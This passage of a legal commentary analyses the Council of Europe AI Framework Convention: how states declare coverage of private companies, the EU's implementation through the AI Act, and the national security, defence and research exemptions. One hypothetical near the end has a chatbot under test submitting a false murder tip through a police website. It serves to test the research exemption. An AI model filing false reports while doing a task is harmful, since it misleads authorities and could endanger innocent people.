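Overheid.nl lists three declarations on private actors. Norway declared when it signed in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine declared when it signed in May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures, but did not name any. The EU declared when it ratified in May 2026 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.

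The database has no declaration from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada or Japan. None of them is late, because a Signatory can wait until it ratifies to make one. In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked about the British government's plans to ratify. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying that states have "broad discretion" over implementation, "including sector-led regulation". Sector-led regulation would fit the second option, but a state could also apply Chapters II to VI sector by sector.

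Switzerland, which has signed the treaty but not declared its choice, shows what voluntary measures might look like in practice. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes a meeting where participants discussed implementing the treaty through codes of ethics, standards and commitments by individual industries. Alongside these measures, officials are drafting a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, with a public consultation due in spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence* by Switzerland's OFCOM. The law firm CMS, in *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, reports that the government had considered both a minimal implementation, with heavier obligations for the state than for companies, and a more comprehensive one.

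### How the EU applies the treaty to companies

The EU's declaration is more qualified than Norway's. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU implements the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, such as its rules on data protection and discrimination. The opt-in therefore creates no separate set of rules for companies. The AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the supermarket's tool will need risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

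This works well where the Act is detailed, but the EU would have to cite its other laws for a system outside the Act's high-risk list. The declaration also covers only private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. A European company that developed a hiring tool only for export would seem to fall outside that wording, although subparagraph (b) would still require the EU to address the risks.

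The EU is joining the convention without its member states joining separately. The European Commission argued in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) that the treaty overlaps so much with the AI Act that the EU alone has the power to conclude it, and the Council agreed. EU law then binds the member states to the agreement. If the EU fails to get its 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the Commission is to propose that member states be allowed to join alongside it.

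Article 27, paragraph 2 would matter more in that case. The Explanatory Report says it permits EU member states to apply EU law, including court decisions, among themselves on matters the treaty covers (paragraph 147). Other Parties, which could include Norway, may do the same to the extent that EU internal market rules bind them. All these states keep their full treaty obligations to Parties outside the arrangement, such as Japan if it ratifies (paragraph 148). Article 27 also lets Parties keep applying earlier agreements, including trade agreements, unless these would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (paragraph 146).

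### The case against the choice, and the replies

In the draft opinion that accompanied Ævarsdóttir's report, the Assembly's legal affairs committee called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". It objected that people could not predict which obligations would apply where, and that human rights law already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, saw "an important protection gap", partly because states could rely on non-binding rules. In 2020, the Assembly had already found that companies' voluntary ethical principles were not enough to regulate AI. It also wanted states to always treat AI in recruitment as high-risk.

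The final text requires every Party to address the risks that private companies create, so some of the criticism fits it poorly. An open letter from civil society groups in March 2024 warned that leaving the private sector out would give companies "a blank check". The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that month to limiting the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them. The narrower objection about legal certainty and weak measures still applies.

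Defenders of the compromise can argue that it widened participation, since a treaty that required equal coverage might have lost some of the five signatories from outside Europe. This is plausible, but none of the five has ratified. The argument also supports flexibility in general more than this particular version, because an opt-out would have accommodated reluctant states while keeping companies covered everywhere else.

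Article 24 provides a more concrete safeguard by requiring each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done under both subparagraphs (paragraph 136). Ævarsdóttir writes that the negotiators added this reporting duty as part of the deal on scope, and regards it as compensation for the unequal treatment of companies. The Conference may also examine the effects of declarations (paragraph 132). It cannot order a Party to change course, so the safeguard's effectiveness depends heavily on how closely it reads the reports. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a stronger text, notes that similar committees helped turn the organisation's treaties on cybercrime and data protection into global benchmarks.

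Existing human rights law also limits what a Party can allow. Stoyanova argues that subparagraph (b), much like the European Convention on Human Rights, imposes positive obligations on states to regulate private actors, including duties to prevent harm. A Council of Europe member state that let employers use AI to discriminate freely could therefore lose a case at the European Court of Human Rights, whichever option it had declared. The argument has less force in Canada or Japan, where the court has no jurisdiction.

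Ævarsdóttir did not propose an amendment on companies because she thought reopening the negotiations was unrealistic. She expected every Council of Europe member state that ratified to apply Chapters II to VI in full, and the committee strongly called on them to do so in its draft opinion. Ukraine, a member state, has since declared that it will not, though it has yet to ratify and can still change its position.

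## The exemptions for national security, defence and research

Article 3 of the treaty contains three exemptions for AI activities, each worded differently. Under paragraph 2, a Party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to national security activities. Under paragraph 3, the treaty does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Paragraph 4 excludes national defence without any conditions.

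### National security

Under paragraph 2, a Party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of" its national security interests. The exemption rests on the understanding that these activities are consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the Party's democratic institutions and processes. A government can still choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services.

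The Explanatory Report states in paragraph 32 that the exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it can cover a private contractor that sorts intercepted messages for an intelligence service. Other treaties continue to bind the state, including the European and American conventions on human rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Any interference with rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of those rights and, "as applicable", be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The words "as applicable" tie the test of necessity and proportionality to the state's existing obligations.

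The Explanatory Report also sets limits that Article 3 does not spell out. The exemption applies "only if and insofar" as the activities relate to protecting national security. Dual-use systems remain covered by the treaty to the extent that they are intended for purposes other than national security. The treaty also covers regular law enforcement, even against threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. Neither the treaty nor the report defines national security.

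The negotiators had considered tighter wording. The December 2023 draft offered four options:

| Version | Activities or measures | What a Party may do | Link to human rights law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Those that protect "essential" security interests | Not apply the treaty | Only "if" they comply with it and respect democratic institutions |
| Option A2 | Those that seek to protect an "essential" security interest | Not apply the treaty | Only "if" they comply with it |
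| Option B | Those the Party "determines are necessary" for its security | Take the measures | Must be consistent with it |
| Option C | Those "necessary to protect" essential security interests | Restrict the treaty's provisions | Only "if" they comply with it |
| Final text | Those "related to the protection of" security interests | Not apply the treaty | "With the understanding that" they comply with it and respect democratic institutions |

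The final text omits "essential", so lesser security interests count too. It also replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the earlier wording, an intelligence service that broke human rights law would have lost the exemption. The new phrase looks more like a shared assumption, and the Drafters do not say in paragraph 32 that a breach brings an activity back under the treaty, though a critic could still read the phrase as a condition. But the negotiators dropped the words in Option B that would have let each Party determine for itself what its security required.

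### One face recognition system with two users

Suppose a Party buys a face recognition system. The police use it to identify shoplifters from shop cameras, and the intelligence service uses it to follow suspected foreign agents. The treaty applies to the police searches because they are regular law enforcement, and this includes its duties on documentation, risk assessment and remedies. The Party does not have to apply the treaty to the intelligence searches, even though the software is the same.

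Collecting the photos, training the model and measuring how often it confuses one person with another serve both the police and the security service. The Party should treat this work as covered by the Convention, because the police depend on it and the exemption holds only "insofar" as an activity relates to national security.

A harder case would be a search for explosives stolen from a quarry. The Explanatory Report keeps crimes and threats to public security within the treaty's scope, but a minister could take the search outside it by saying that national security is also at stake. Paragraph 32 uses both "public security" and "national security" without explaining where one ends and the other begins.

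Article 3 does not specify who decides whether an activity falls under the national security exemption. In practice the government will decide first, perhaps in secret. A national court or the Party's oversight body might disagree, if domestic law lets it see the files. Another Party could raise the matter in negotiations or at the Conference of the Parties, but only if it knew about it. As Ævarsdóttir points out, the reporting duty in Article 24 does not cover this exemption, so a government that labelled a whole system a security matter would not have to report this.

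There are some arguments against such a label. The negotiators considered wording that would have let each Party determine its own security needs, but left it out. In the preamble, the states also oppose the use of AI for repressive purposes, including arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, which supports a narrow reading of the national security exemption.

### Objections to the security exemption

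Human rights bodies and civil society groups objected to the exemption until the end of the negotiations. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions warned that AI surveillance and data collection could affect privacy, freedom of movement, peaceful assembly and expression. It pointed out that human rights treaties already allow states to restrict rights for national security, subject to conditions. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights wanted any exemption to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate. Amnesty International opposed blanket exemptions for security, defence and research.

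Ævarsdóttir would have accepted a conditional opt-out for private companies, but not a full exemption for national security. She cited the Council of Europe's amended data protection treaty, which covers data processing for national security but allows exceptions. Building on Option C, she proposed that a Party could restrict the AI treaty's provisions where necessary to protect its security or defence. The Assembly's legal affairs committee included this proposal in its draft opinion, but the final treaty kept both exemptions.

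The main reply is that existing human rights law fills the gap, as the Drafters indicate in paragraph 32. This is a serious argument in Europe, where people can challenge security measures before the European Court of Human Rights. But *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), by Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, notes that the Court has been inconsistent about how much latitude it gives states in security cases. The paper also says that NGOs and UN special rapporteurs have already documented the use of security arguments to avoid human rights duties in AI. In Canada and Japan, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies, but the UN committee that monitors it cannot issue binding judgments.

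Existing law also lacks some of the treaty's practical duties. A person whom the intelligence service wrongly matched to a foreign agent would still have a right to private life, but the treaty would not require anyone to document the system or give that person enough information to contest the match. If the person never learned of the match, they could hardly challenge it in court.

The Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, argued that a treaty that creates no new rights needs no security loophole. A government could answer that the duties to document and disclose are new and might expose its methods. But secrecy alone is a weak reason for a full exemption, because paragraph 99 of the Explanatory Report already allows exceptions to the information duties in Article 14 for security and other important public interests. An intelligence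 service could have kept many of its secrets under those ordinary rules.

### National defence

Paragraph 4 reads in full, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The wording comes from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty of 1949. The Explanatory Report adds in paragraph 36 that the exemption does not place AI in defence outside international law.

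A Party can choose to apply the treaty to national security but not to defence, where it could only adopt similar rules for its armed forces in national law. Paragraph 4 also lacks the understanding about human rights and democracy, so another Party could not invoke that understanding against a military project. If the intelligence service in the face recognition example belonged to the defence ministry, the government would have a reason to describe the service's searches as defence instead of security.

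The Drafters' comments on dual-use systems concern only national security. Babická and Giacomin worry about systems that armies develop and civilians later adopt. If the police took over a face recognition model from the army, the treaty would cover how the police used it. It is less clear whether the treaty would also cover how the army had trained the model, because the Drafters address that kind of question only for research.

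The Statute does not fully justify this exclusion. Babická and Giacomin accept that it places weapons, alliances, military spending and the conduct of operations outside the Council of Europe's competence. But other articles of the Statute give the organisation authority over human rights, and the European Convention on Human Rights has an article on derogations in wartime, which would be unnecessary if the Convention stopped applying in war.

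In 2023 the Parliamentary Assembly itself endorsed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control, although it considered the UN treaty on certain conventional weapons the right forum for regulating them. The Statute can explain why the Drafters avoided regulating weapons, but not why the Convention should also exclude other defence uses of AI, which may include an army's use of it to select recruits.

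### Research and development

The research exemption applies only if the AI system is not yet available for use and its testing does not have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Explanatory Report adds in paragraph 33 that exempt research should still follow human rights law, domestic law and recognised ethical and professional standards.

If a developer tests an unreleased face recognition system on photos of volunteers in a laboratory, the exemption should apply. But if the developer connects it to live cameras in a railway station, the treaty applies, because the test could interfere with passengers' privacy.

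The treaty does not specify who must have access to a system for it to count as available. The Explanatory Report lists making a system available as a separate stage from deployment (paragraph 15), which suggests that the exemption can end before anyone has used the system for its intended purpose. It remains unclear whether access for the developer's own staff or a few trial customers would be enough.

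After release, the system must "in principle" comply with the treaty, including in its design and development (paragraph 34), so the exemption partly postpones the treaty's requirements. A developer who kept no record of where the training photos came from might be unable to produce one later, so it would be wise to keep records from the start. However, the rule for released systems appears only in the commentary, and "in principle" leaves room for exceptions.

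Babická and Giacomin object that the exemption prevents an early check on whether new technology complies with human rights. Paragraph 34 partly addresses this objection, but the check may still come too late, since the Drafters write in paragraph 90 that certain risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage".

The December 2023 draft shows that the negotiators disagreed about whether and how to exempt research. Option A exempted research unless it involved testing or using an AI system in a way that could interfere with rights. Option C protected only research that complied with domestic law, and a separate proposal would have applied the treaty to research. The final text is stricter than Option A in one respect, because its research exemption does not cover systems already on the market.

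### What still applies to exempt research

Article 3 keeps two provisions in force even for exempt research. One is Article 13, on safe innovation, which calls on Parties to enable, as appropriate, controlled environments for developing and testing AI under official supervision. The Drafters suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a system while working closely with the regulator (paragraph 92). Parties could also use special guidance or no-action letters, in which a regulator explains how it will approach a new kind of system.

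The Drafters expect sandboxes to expose problems before a system is widely used, let regulators try out different approaches and help small companies that cannot afford much legal advice (paragraph 93). They also argue that a lack of regulation can hinder innovation, because new systems build on earlier ones and developers cannot safely do this if the earlier systems are insecure (paragraph 91).

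Testing a system in a sandbox does not exempt it from the treaty. The railway station trial could take place in one, under the data protection authority's supervision, but it could still interfere with passengers' rights, so the treaty's other duties would apply too. The Drafters also require the sandbox itself to avoid adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The other provision is Article 25, paragraph 2, under which Parties are to exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research (paragraph 139). The Drafters want academics, industry and civil society to take part, but the duty falls on states and does not oblige a laboratory to report an accident. Paragraph 137 describes co-operation as a duty to give "the greatest measure of assistance", which is stronger than Article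 25 itself, where the Parties undertake only to co-operate.

### A false tip to the police

The two conditions are harder to apply when a developer experiments on a product it already sells. Suppose an AI company in a Party tests how well its publicly available chatbot handles tasks on the web, and the chatbot submits a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. The police mark the tip as spam.

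The research exemption would probably not apply. The chatbot was already available for use, so it would fail the first condition, even though the company was using it for research.

The company could argue that the relevant system was the chatbot's model combined with experimental tools that nobody outside the company could use. This argument has some basis, since the treaty defines AI systems, not models. Even if it succeeded, the testing would still have to meet the second condition. A false tip about a murder could lead officers to search an innocent person's home or arrest them. The condition covers potential interference, so it would not matter that this tip was marked as spam. The same test with an unreleased model on a copy of the website, cut off from the internet, would probably be exempt.

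Losing the exemption would not in itself make the treaty's detailed rules apply to the company. The company is a private actor, so unless it was acting for a public authority, the consequences would depend on the Party's declaration. Whether or not the exemption applied, the Party should share information, as appropriate, about any significant risk the incident revealed.

### The AI Act's exclusions

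The EU's AI Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it. According to Babická and Giacomin, the European Commission lobbied for similar exclusions in the treaty. The Act is clearer than the treaty about systems used for both excluded and other purposes. A supplier that sells one face recognition system to both the police and an intelligence service must make it comply with the Act, although the intelligence service's own use remains excluded. The Act's rule on research testing is close to the treaty's. It excludes testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Act also excludes systems that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research, whereas the treaty's exemption ends once a system is available for use.
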